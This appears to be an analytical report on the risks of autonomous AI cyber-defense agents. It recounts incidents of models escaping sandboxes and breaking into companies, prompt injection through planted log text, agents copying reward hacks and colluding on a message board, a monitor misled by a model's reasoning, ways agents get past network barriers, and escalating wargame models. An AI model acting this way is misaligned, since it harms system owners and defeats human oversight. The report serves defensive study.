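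In the OpenAI case, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By contrast, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also after an apparent configuration error. Gemini reportedly took no data.

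Irregular did the testing in both Google's case and Anthropic's, so the two cases may share a cause. Even so, models from four developers exceeded their limits under several different test designs.

### What carries over to defense agents

These models were told to attack a target, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. We therefore can't use these incidents to estimate how often a defensive agent would leave its scope. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

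Defenders may not have those filters either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some of its partners use models with reduced safeguards for defensive work. Agents may also try to cross limits when their task isn't an attack. In a simulation, Anthropic gave its models ordinary software jobs that they could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

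An agent defending a network can easily make Opus 4.7's mistake. Suppose a supplier keeps a server on the hospital's network to manage its scanners, and the server's address includes the hospital's name. The agent could conclude that the server belongs to the hospital because it can reach the server and the name matches, which is roughly how Opus 4.7 reasoned. Neither fact establishes who owns the server or who may authorize changes to it.

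A defensive agent could also repeat Mythos 5's mistake of taking a real system for a simulation, because these agents learn in simulators and designers test them on copies of real networks. Anthropic suspects that a model trained mostly in simulations may assume it is in one when it is unsure. An agent that mistook the hospital's network for its test copy might disconnect the medication-records server to see what happened.

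The incidents also suggest that agents are more likely to overstep when they can't succeed within their limits. A hospital agent will sometimes be in that position, such as when attackers keep returning from servers it isn't allowed to touch, so it needs an acceptable way to fail. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down. A hospital could provide a similar command that hands the incident to a person, and should check that it works.

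### When the attacker writes what the agent reads

Even an agent that interprets its scope correctly may receive false orders through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that language models have no equivalent of the hardware that keeps programs separate from data in ordinary computers.

A defensive agent has to read what attackers have written, including phishing emails, malicious programs and the requests recorded in a server's logs, so it can't avoid much of the danger by staying away from untrusted text, as an office assistant can. Tenable, a security company, demonstrated the problem by planting text in a log. When a customer asked Google's cloud assistant to summarize the log, the planted text led to an attempt to steal the customer's password. Google has since fixed the weakness, according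 to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*. That attack still had to fool a person, but an agent with the power to isolate machines could carry out the planted instruction itself.

Hidden instructions may now come from another AI. In AISI's tests, one agent left malicious instructions where it expected other automated systems to find and follow them.

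Attackers' records can also mislead an AI even when nobody intends to deceive it. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used AI models to review what the attacking agents had done. Semafor reports that one of these models thought another might have overstated its concerns, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was actually a message board where the attacking agents were plotting together.

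Anthropic had the same problem with one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous conduct. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When that reasoning was removed, it flagged about half. A hospital's agent should judge intruders by their actions and give little weight to any explanation they leave.

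It could also split the work between two agents. The first would read the hostile material but have no power to act, and it could pass on only a few fixed items, such as an address and a type of activity. The second could act but would never see the original text. This would keep a planted sentence from reaching the second agent. But an attacker might still get the first agent to report a false item, such as the blood bank's address, so the second would still need independent evidence before acting.

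### How misconduct spreads through a team

Splitting the work has a drawback, because agents that share information can also learn bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could report the fault or break their instructions by submitting code that gamed the test.

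When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

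Models differed a great deal. The agents in the networks ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and studied only programming. Honest work always failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat also showed the others how to pass it. We therefore can't attribute all of the copying to a sense of permission.

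Agents behaved similarly on a large scale in the OpenAI incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other. Vaid's experiments are better evidence on that point because he controlled what each agent saw.

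Suppose a hospital has ten agents that share a record of past incidents. During an attack, one of them gets around its limit on how many computers it may isolate by asking a second agent to isolate the rest. The attack stops, and the system marks the incident as resolved. The shared record now gives the other agents an example of a broken limit that appears to have official approval.

Vaid's results suggest that the hospital should check that an action was permitted before the shared record marks it as a success. It should also remove violations from what the other agents can see, while keeping them in the log for people to review. Starting each incident with a fresh agent may help too. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% did, close to the 32% among agents that had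 seen no cheat.

Warnings from honest agents can reduce cheating, but they come too late once a cheat has succeeded. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. In teams where the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Agents that object also need a way to act. In a separate study of 100 research agents, described by tbreak, about 24% protested against cheating but had no tools to stop it.

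### Enforcing scope outside the model

All of this strengthens the case for limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as firewalls, which don't weaken as the model keeps working. A written limit can become less effective within minutes. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three turns after reading it.

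The table shows three barriers that a hospital could build, and how each might fail.

| Barrier | How it works at the hospital | How an agent could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Network routes | The agent's machine can connect only to the hospital's network and the model's provider | By working through an office computer that has web access |
| Credentials | A separate program holds the passwords and uses them only for approved requests | By finding other passwords in files or emails |
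| Permitted targets | A gateway checks every command against a list of the hospital's machines | By sending a harmful command to a machine on the list |

Several of these failures occurred in 2026. Anthropic's research model reached the internet through the machines it had permission to attack. Mythos 5 entered the security company's database with credentials that the company's scanner had leaked. AISI's agents misused a connection meant for downloading tools. The hospital therefore has to restrict the machines its agent controls as well as the agent itself, which is difficult when staff need those machines to have web access. The hospital should also identify machines on its target list by something more reliable than a name, because a shared name misled Opus 4.7.

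Barriers can fail because people misconfigure them. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, and nobody had noticed that it was wrong. Before every evaluation, it now asks testing companies to verify the isolation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It has also added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. A hospital could copy the first two measures directly. The third needs more care, because ending the task during an attack would leave the hospital without its agent.

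Barriers of this kind cannot stop an agent from taking a permitted action that is unwise. The medication-records server belongs on the hospital's list of targets, and the agent needs the password to disconnect it, so a mistaken disconnection would pass every check in the table.

### Judgment when a barrier fails

Anthropic concludes that Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail". The hospital needs the same from its defense agent. If a technician misconfigures the firewall, the clinic's computer abroad may be safe only because the agent declines to interfere with it.

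The wording of a limit can help agents stay within it. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a model given only the claim has to guess what its operators intended. This is another reason to state a prohibition even where the agent's permissions already enforce it.

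Training can also help. Anthropic sometimes gives models tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards them only for accepting failure. It left early versions of this training out of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a later comparison, a version that received more of this training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). Defenders face a similar trade-off, since an agent that gives up readily when unsure might also give up during a real attack.

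Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the incidents, designed to provoke misconduct, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have learned better conduct, or they may be better at noticing that they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models caused severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so the results can't show what they would do if they mistook a real network for a fake one.

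A hospital could get more direct evidence by running a drill on its live network. It would set up a real machine that is not on the agent's list of permitted machines, open a route to it, and see whether the agent reports the opening or uses it. An agent that dismissed the machine as simulated would be wrong, and no one else could be harmed because the hospital owns the machine. One good result proves little, so the hospital would have to repeat the drill many times, with variations. Even 60 independent drills without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 5%.

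## Whether defensive agents could escalate a conflict

When an agent oversteps its limits, the harm usually falls on whoever owns the computers it affects. If those computers belong to a foreign government, the harm could spread much further. Officials there would have to work out whether another state had attacked them, and they might retaliate before they knew.

There is no public record of a defensive agent causing such a crisis. The evidence consists of plausible scenarios, the history of cyber conflict between states, and experiments in which people or language models play national leaders.

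### Striking the wrong state

In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secrets, told Wired magazine about a program called MonsterMind. It would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and block the attack automatically, as other programs had done for decades. It would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to the Wired passage in Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes MonsterMind as a plan, and SecurityWeek as a tool under development. Neither gives evidence that it ever launched a counterattack.

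Snowden worried that such a system could hit an innocent country. In his example, someone in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States strikes back at Russia. Russian officials would know they had done nothing and see the American strike as unprovoked. If they retaliated, Americans who still believed the false clues would think Russia had attacked twice.

An agent could escalate a conflict if its objective rewarded stopping attacks and its limits let it strike any system it confidently attributed to the attacker. Requiring more confidence would make strikes on the wrong system rarer, but banning the agent from acting outside the defended network would prevent them.

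### Defense that looks like preparation for attack

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The problem is acute in cyberspace because someone who has broken into a system to spy can often sabotage it too.

Suppose a government tells an agent to give the earliest possible warning of attacks on the country's power grid. The agent finds that the best warnings come from inside a foreign military's network, so it breaks in, damaging nothing, and leaves software that lets it return. Months later, during a territorial dispute, the foreign military discovers the software. Its engineers can work out what the software can do, but not why it was put there. Its commanders may conclude that an attack is coming and decide to strike first.

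The agent has done what its objective rewards. The objective includes no penalty for alarming another state, and no limit keeps the agent from entering foreign networks solely to observe. Proposals to license hacking back often treat observation as the mild option. For example, a US bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to monitor the attacker. This may be mild when the computer belongs to a criminal, but a military could easily interpret it as preparation for an attack.

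### Machines answering machines

Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. If the retaliation is also automatic, the two systems can keep responding to each other.

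An exchange between agents grows or fades depending on how each response compares with the one before. If every response is 10% stronger than the last, the exchange is more than 100 times as intense after 50 responses, which takes less than a minute at one response per second. If every response is 10% weaker, the intensity falls to about half a percent of its original level after the same number. Real responses don't fit neatly on one scale, but the example shows that small differences in the agents' settings could greatly change the outcome.

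An exchange between two defensive agents would keep escalating if both were rewarded for making the other side stop, because each would try something stronger whenever its last response failed. A cap on how strongly and how many times an agent may respond before a person decides what to do next would limit this escalation. Agents confined to their own networks could still block more and more of each other's traffic, which would be a nuisance for anyone who relied on the connection but much less likely to start a war than actions outside those networks.

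Stock markets had a similar problem on May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. The exchange could do this because it ran the market. Nobody has that power over two hostile states, so each would have to build a pause into its own agent.

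*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites MonsterMind as a sign that governments are already willing to automate retaliation. It warns that if several sides do so, a false alarm could become a full-scale war before humans intervene. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that autonomous systems could raise the risk of nuclear war, because leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war may turn to nuclear weapons sooner, but could also lower it by giving leaders more time and making military communications more resilient. Agents that only contain attacks fit the second possibility better.

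### Reaching a military or nuclear system

Some of the satellites and networks that militaries use to command nuclear weapons also serve conventional forces, so an agent could reach one of them without anyone planning it. For example, an agent might trace an intruder from server to server and disable each one, including a server that relays missile attack warnings and other messages for a foreign military. When the warnings stop, commanders may suspect that an enemy is blinding them before a first strike. A Russian land-based missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so leaders who fear losing their weapons have little time to investigate.

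The problem here is that the agent is allowed to act on any machine the attacker has used. A list of permitted systems is safer because it excludes any system its writers don't know about. A rule against touching nuclear systems would not be enough, because states keep the details of those systems secret and the agent might not recognize one.

A military's agent could also cause a crisis without leaving its own network. If it isolated early-warning computers because they seemed infected, commanders would be unable to detect incoming missiles and might not know why. The agent should therefore need approval to disconnect such computers, however likely an infection seems. American commanders have judged the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems to be fairly minimal, partly because much of the equipment is old and has few connections, but its replacements will probably have more.

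A hospital's agent that stays on the hospital's network is very unlikely to start a conflict in any of these ways. The danger comes mainly from agents that governments run, and from those that companies use against foreign targets with a government's permission.

### How states and people have responded so far

States have attacked each other's networks for decades without going to war over it. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found cyber conflict between only 20 of the 126 pairs of rival states it examined, and most of that conflict was limited. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine around the world and did billions of dollars in damage, but no government treated it as a reason for war.

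*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers 48 propositions about cyber conflict that other scholars had collected. One is that cyber conflict has escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. Another is that it may invite escalation and miscalculation. Lohn also mentions the idea that cyber operations act as a "pressure release valve" by giving a government under pressure to respond an option short of using force.

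Experiments also suggest that people are cautious about escalating cyber conflicts. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider found that the Americans they surveyed were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with comparable effects. In *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017), Schneider examined wargames held in the United States between 2011 and 2016, in which officials and experts acted out a conflict. Players hesitated to launch cyberattacks before fighting had begun, and they showed restraint when cyberattacks hit them.

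None of this evidence is conclusive. Members of the public don't make these decisions, and players in a wargame know that the damage isn't real. The historical record consists mostly of spying and minor disruption, and governments keep some of their responses secret. Still, history, surveys and games all suggest that people often leave a cyberattack unanswered or answer it mildly.

### Why that restraint may depend on people

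In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Kraprayoon and Ee summarize a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These AI systems would be able to run an entire hacking campaign of a kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Kraprayoon and Ee think such systems could be feasible before the end of the decade.

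Kraprayoon and Ee argue that past operations rarely escalated partly because people ran them carefully and could pause, redirect or abort them. They don't expect autonomous agents to change governments' basic reasons for avoiding war, and they worry more about accidents. Agents would allow more frequent attacks on military systems, and people understand less well how these agents might fail. An operation that spread too far, or that looked like an attack on nuclear command systems, could cause a crisis before anyone had clarified the intent behind it.

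A defensive agent that only isolates machines and blocks traffic has little in common with offensive systems, but one that hacks back raises many of the same problems.

The surveys and wargames partly support their argument, because people showed restraint largely by choosing not to retaliate, and a system that retaliates automatically removes that choice. Designers could let an agent choose not to retaliate, but its objective would have to give it a reason to do so.

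However, states have also held back because they feared war, and that fear doesn't depend on whether people or agents operate the computers. As long as people decide whether to answer a cyberattack with force, agents could make exchanges of cyberattacks much more intense without starting a war. The danger is greatest when leaders have only minutes to decide, as they might if an agent disrupted a nuclear warning system.

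### Language models in simulated crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five models tested escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when they would escalate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) emphasizes that the models entered arms races even from neutral starts.

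However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the models took more peaceful actions than escalatory ones, and rarely took violent or nuclear actions. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also long out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

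The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

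No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, and opponents could not tell accidents from deliberate moves. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Models sometimes tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was.

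*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear escalation. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time.

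GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, whereas Payne's models faced a rival that could retaliate over many turns. During a long contest, models may take steps that they would not take at the outset. This explanation remains a guess because the two studies also gave the models different options.

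The answers were also often inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases.

Instructions also affect how models behave. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played a game about sovereignty over Greenland. All of them escalated more when their instructions primed them for coercion, and framing the situation around norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, not only violence. The results suggest that an agent told to "deter" attackers could behave quite differently from one told to keep a network running.

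Models may also behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt said they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's average went down. The strongest influence on the ratings also shifted, from the chance of success in 17 of the models to civilian casualties in 12. A defensive agent that passes an obvious test of restraint might act differently on a real network.

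### How far the games resemble network defense

These experiments are weak evidence of how often a defensive agent would escalate. The models played national leaders, and the researchers gave them armies, rivals and, in most cases, nuclear weapons. A defensive agent can't threaten anyone unless its designers have given it a way to do so. Models may also draw more on the many books and articles about nuclear strategy when they play a Cold War leader than when they decide whether to block a network address.

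The games resemble network defense in that a model has to judge an opponent's intentions under time pressure and from incomplete evidence, and the opponent can't see whether an aggressive act was a mistake. If deadlines make models more aggressive, an agent might be most likely to strike back when ransomware is about to reach an important server.

A more relevant experiment would put two defensive agents in charge of simulated networks belonging to rival states. Each would have the tools to enter the other's network but be instructed not to. The researchers could plant a false clue or cause an accident, and count how often the agents left their own networks, how strongly they responded and how often they called a person. They should repeat each test many times, with and without a deadline. A version in which the agents had no route to each other's networks would show how much of the risk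 a limit on scope removes.

### Proposed limits between states

Two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts published proposals in September 2026. AsiaOne reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The other participant, Jiang, would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for incidents involving AI, which a government could use to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

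Kraprayoon and Ee want states to promise never to use autonomous cyber agents against nuclear command systems, even on a person's orders. They also want states to confirm that existing norms against attacking civilians and critical infrastructure apply to such agents.

Rules about "attacks" may miss defensive agents, because a state that disables a foreign server in response to an intrusion will probably call that defense. A better rule would cover actions such as entering, altering or disabling a foreign system, whatever the reason. Jiang sees a similar problem with "meaningful human control" and wants a shared definition so that the two countries can't use the phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy.

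Governments have agreed on much less. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Washington in September 2026. In their summaries of that meeting, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents, while China said that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

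Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a narrower understanding about major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

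Under Bessent's wording, the agreement would seem to forbid a military's defensive agent from disabling a foreign server on its own, unless setting the agent's limits beforehand counts as human involvement. The narrower version might not cover the agent at all, since disabling one server is hardly a major strike.

### Verification and incentives

Lonergan points out that the new dialogue and channel have no means of enforcement or verification. She regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. Such measures can be useful without inspections, but only if both sides use them in a crisis.

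Hotlines between governments may not stop defensive agents from escalating a conflict. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline this slow can't interrupt an exchange between machines, but it could still help afterward, when leaders are deciding whether to retaliate by other means.

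A government could also misuse the hotline by ordering an attack and then blaming it on a malfunctioning agent. Tamper-evident logs would help an honest government prove that its agent had malfunctioned, but sharing them would reveal how its defenses work.

A binding treaty on these agents would be harder to verify than one on missiles, which inspectors can count, because operators could change some of an agent's limits in its settings as soon as the inspectors leave. Testing the agent's behavior doesn't solve the problem either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* states that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model in military use will make decisions that escalate a conflict catastrophically.

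States also have reasons to avoid strict limits. Each may fear that its rival's agents will act faster. The US Army is already considering giving its agents more freedom in wartime, when an adversary is most likely to misread their actions. Kraprayoon and Ee think a complete ban on highly autonomous cyber agents is unlikely to succeed. They note that earlier attempts at cyber arms control made little progress and that states have not reached a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

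A state can limit its own agents without a treaty, and it has a selfish reason to do so, because it would suffer from a war that its agents started by mistake. Confining them to its own networks slows its defense very little, since they can still isolate machines and block traffic within seconds. The state gives up automatic retaliation, but its leaders can still order retaliation later, when investigators have had time to find out who attacked.

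## Who can lawfully authorize an agent to act

An agent has no legal authority of its own, so someone who does must authorize and take responsibility for what it does. Within a country, permission to act on a computer normally comes from whoever controls it, and sometimes from a court or a statute that overrides them. A state that disrupts a computer in another country usually needs that country's consent or an excuse that international law recognizes. A government that wants to retaliate after an attack has legal powers that a hospital lacks, but it can't necessarily delegate them to an agent.

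### Computer-crime law

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and take information from it or damage it. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person can commit an offense by trying to access a program or data they know they have no permission to access, even if the attempt fails. Neither act has a general exception for victims defending themselves against an attack.

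The hospital can generally authorize its agent to suspend accounts, isolate computers and block traffic, because it controls those systems. Logging in to the clinic's computer, unlike blocking its address, involves accessing another organization's system. *Rethinking Active Defense*, by Shackelford, Charoen and colleagues, cites an assessment that the American debate is inconclusive but that most analysis finds private hacking back illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The paper also describes uncertainty about the legality of milder techniques such as decoys, which some governments recommend. A disconnection that is legal under computer-crime law may still breach a contract, or amount to negligence if it hurts a patient.

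An agent can have a working password without having permission to use it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court compared authorization to gates that are either up or down, but left open whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies do too. If they do, an agent defending a hospital, for example, has to stay within the hospital's contracts and policies as well as its network settings.

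Signed agreements can also widen the scope of what the agent may do. The hospital's maintenance contract with the supplier that manages its scanners could allow the agent to isolate the supplier's server during an attack. The agent could then check the server against a list of signed agreements, which requires no legal judgment. Such consent lets the agent act on other people's computers without hacking back, but the hospital has to know beforehand whose computers will matter, and nobody would have thought to ask the clinic.

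The clinic is also in another country, whose own computer-crime law applies. A company in the US program of August 2026 may be protected under US law and still face prosecution in the clinic's country.

### When no person chose the act

Suppose the hospital tells its agent to stay inside the network, but the agent breaks into the clinic's computer and patients lose their appointments. Criminal charges would be hard to prove, because both statutes generally require that a person intended the access or knew it was unauthorized, and the hospital's staff intended the agent to stay inside. Charges could be easier to prove if a manager had already watched the agent break out twice and left it running, since a jury might conclude that she knew what would happen.

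The clinic could sue for compensation instead. The American act allows civil claims, but only for violations of the act, so the clinic would again have trouble proving intent. The act also rules out claims under it for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim looks more promising. The clinic would argue that the hospital owed it a duty of care and failed to test the agent or restrict its connections. But courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and the two sides might first have to argue about which country's law applies.

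The hospital is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to take the opposite view.

The company that sold the agent may share liability, depending on its contract with the hospital. The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states had until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so an injured patient could use it but the clinic could not.

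If accountability moves to the design of the system, as Yazdinejad and colleagues propose, someone at the hospital has to sign each setting so that a regulator has a person to question. The log should record who signed the settings in force when the agent acted.

A state has limited room to avoid responsibility for its military's agent by arguing that no person chose the agent's act. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which courts treat as largely reflecting customary law, a state is responsible for its military's acts even when soldiers exceed their orders, and responsibility doesn't generally require intent. Yazdinejad and colleagues therefore probably overstate the difficulty for military agents when they suggest that attribution and sovereignty depend on identifiable human intent. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures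 of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, repeatedly concludes that the state deploying the agent would be responsible for its mistakes. Attribution is a more serious concern for private operators, because a state isn't automatically responsible for what a power company's agent does abroad.

### The rules for a state's agent

No treaty is devoted to cyber operations, and O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, thinks one is unlikely soon, so lawyers have to interpret older rules. The best-known attempt is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. The manual is not binding, but many states have since published positions that agree or disagree with it. For an agent acting outside an armed conflict, the table separates what software could check under each rule from what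 requires judgment.

| Rule | Effect | What software could check | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Protects systems in one state from interference by another | Roughly where a server is | Whether the interference is serious enough to count |
| Due diligence | Obliges a state not to let its territory be used to harm others | Whether anyone warned the state, and when | Whether it did what it reasonably could |
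| Countermeasures | Excuse a breach of law that answers another state's breach | Whether a demand went out and whether staff can reverse the action | Who is responsible and what is proportionate |
| Necessity | Excuses a breach that is the only way to avert a grave peril | Whether a vital system is failing | Whether there was any other way |
| Self-defense | Permits force against an armed attack | How many machines have stopped working | Whether the attack is grave enough and force is the last resort |
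| Retorsion | Covers acts that are unfriendly but lawful | Whether the action is on an approved list | Whether an untried action is lawful |

**Sovereignty.** States disagree about when a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty. Under France's 2019 position, any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means is a violation. The British government has said since 2018 that sovereignty is a principle, but that no separate rule forbids cyber operations that violate it. On the British view, disabling the clinic's server would be unlawful only if it broke some other rule, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Designers can avoid this dispute by having the agent treat any entry into a foreign system as a violation that needs an excuse.

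**Due diligence.** In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the same principle to computers: a state that knows someone is using its territory for a seriously harmful cyber operation must take feasible steps to stop it. Some governments, including that of the United States, doubt that this is binding law in cyberspace. If it is, it also applies to defenders. A government that learned that a hospital's agent was damaging computers abroad would have to step in, even though it hadn't deployed the agent.

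Due diligence also matters because only a state can take countermeasures, and only against a state that has wronged it. The hospital can't take them, and its government can't take them against a criminal gang as such. The government would have to show that a foreign state directed the gang or broke its due diligence duty by letting the gang operate.

The government must then call on that state to stop, and must also announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it may skip the announcement. Stroppa thinks it must still first demand that the state stop, although she notes that some scholars doubt this. An agent could send the demand in a second, but it would hardly count as a demand if the other side had no time to comply.

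Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, aim to restore lawful conduct rather than punish, and be reversible as far as possible. They may not involve force, and they must end once the other state complies. An agent that monitors only network traffic wouldn't know that the other state had agreed to the victim's demands, so someone would have to tell it.

If a state blames the wrong state for an attack, as Turla's victims could easily have done, its countermeasures are unlawful even if the mistake was reasonable.

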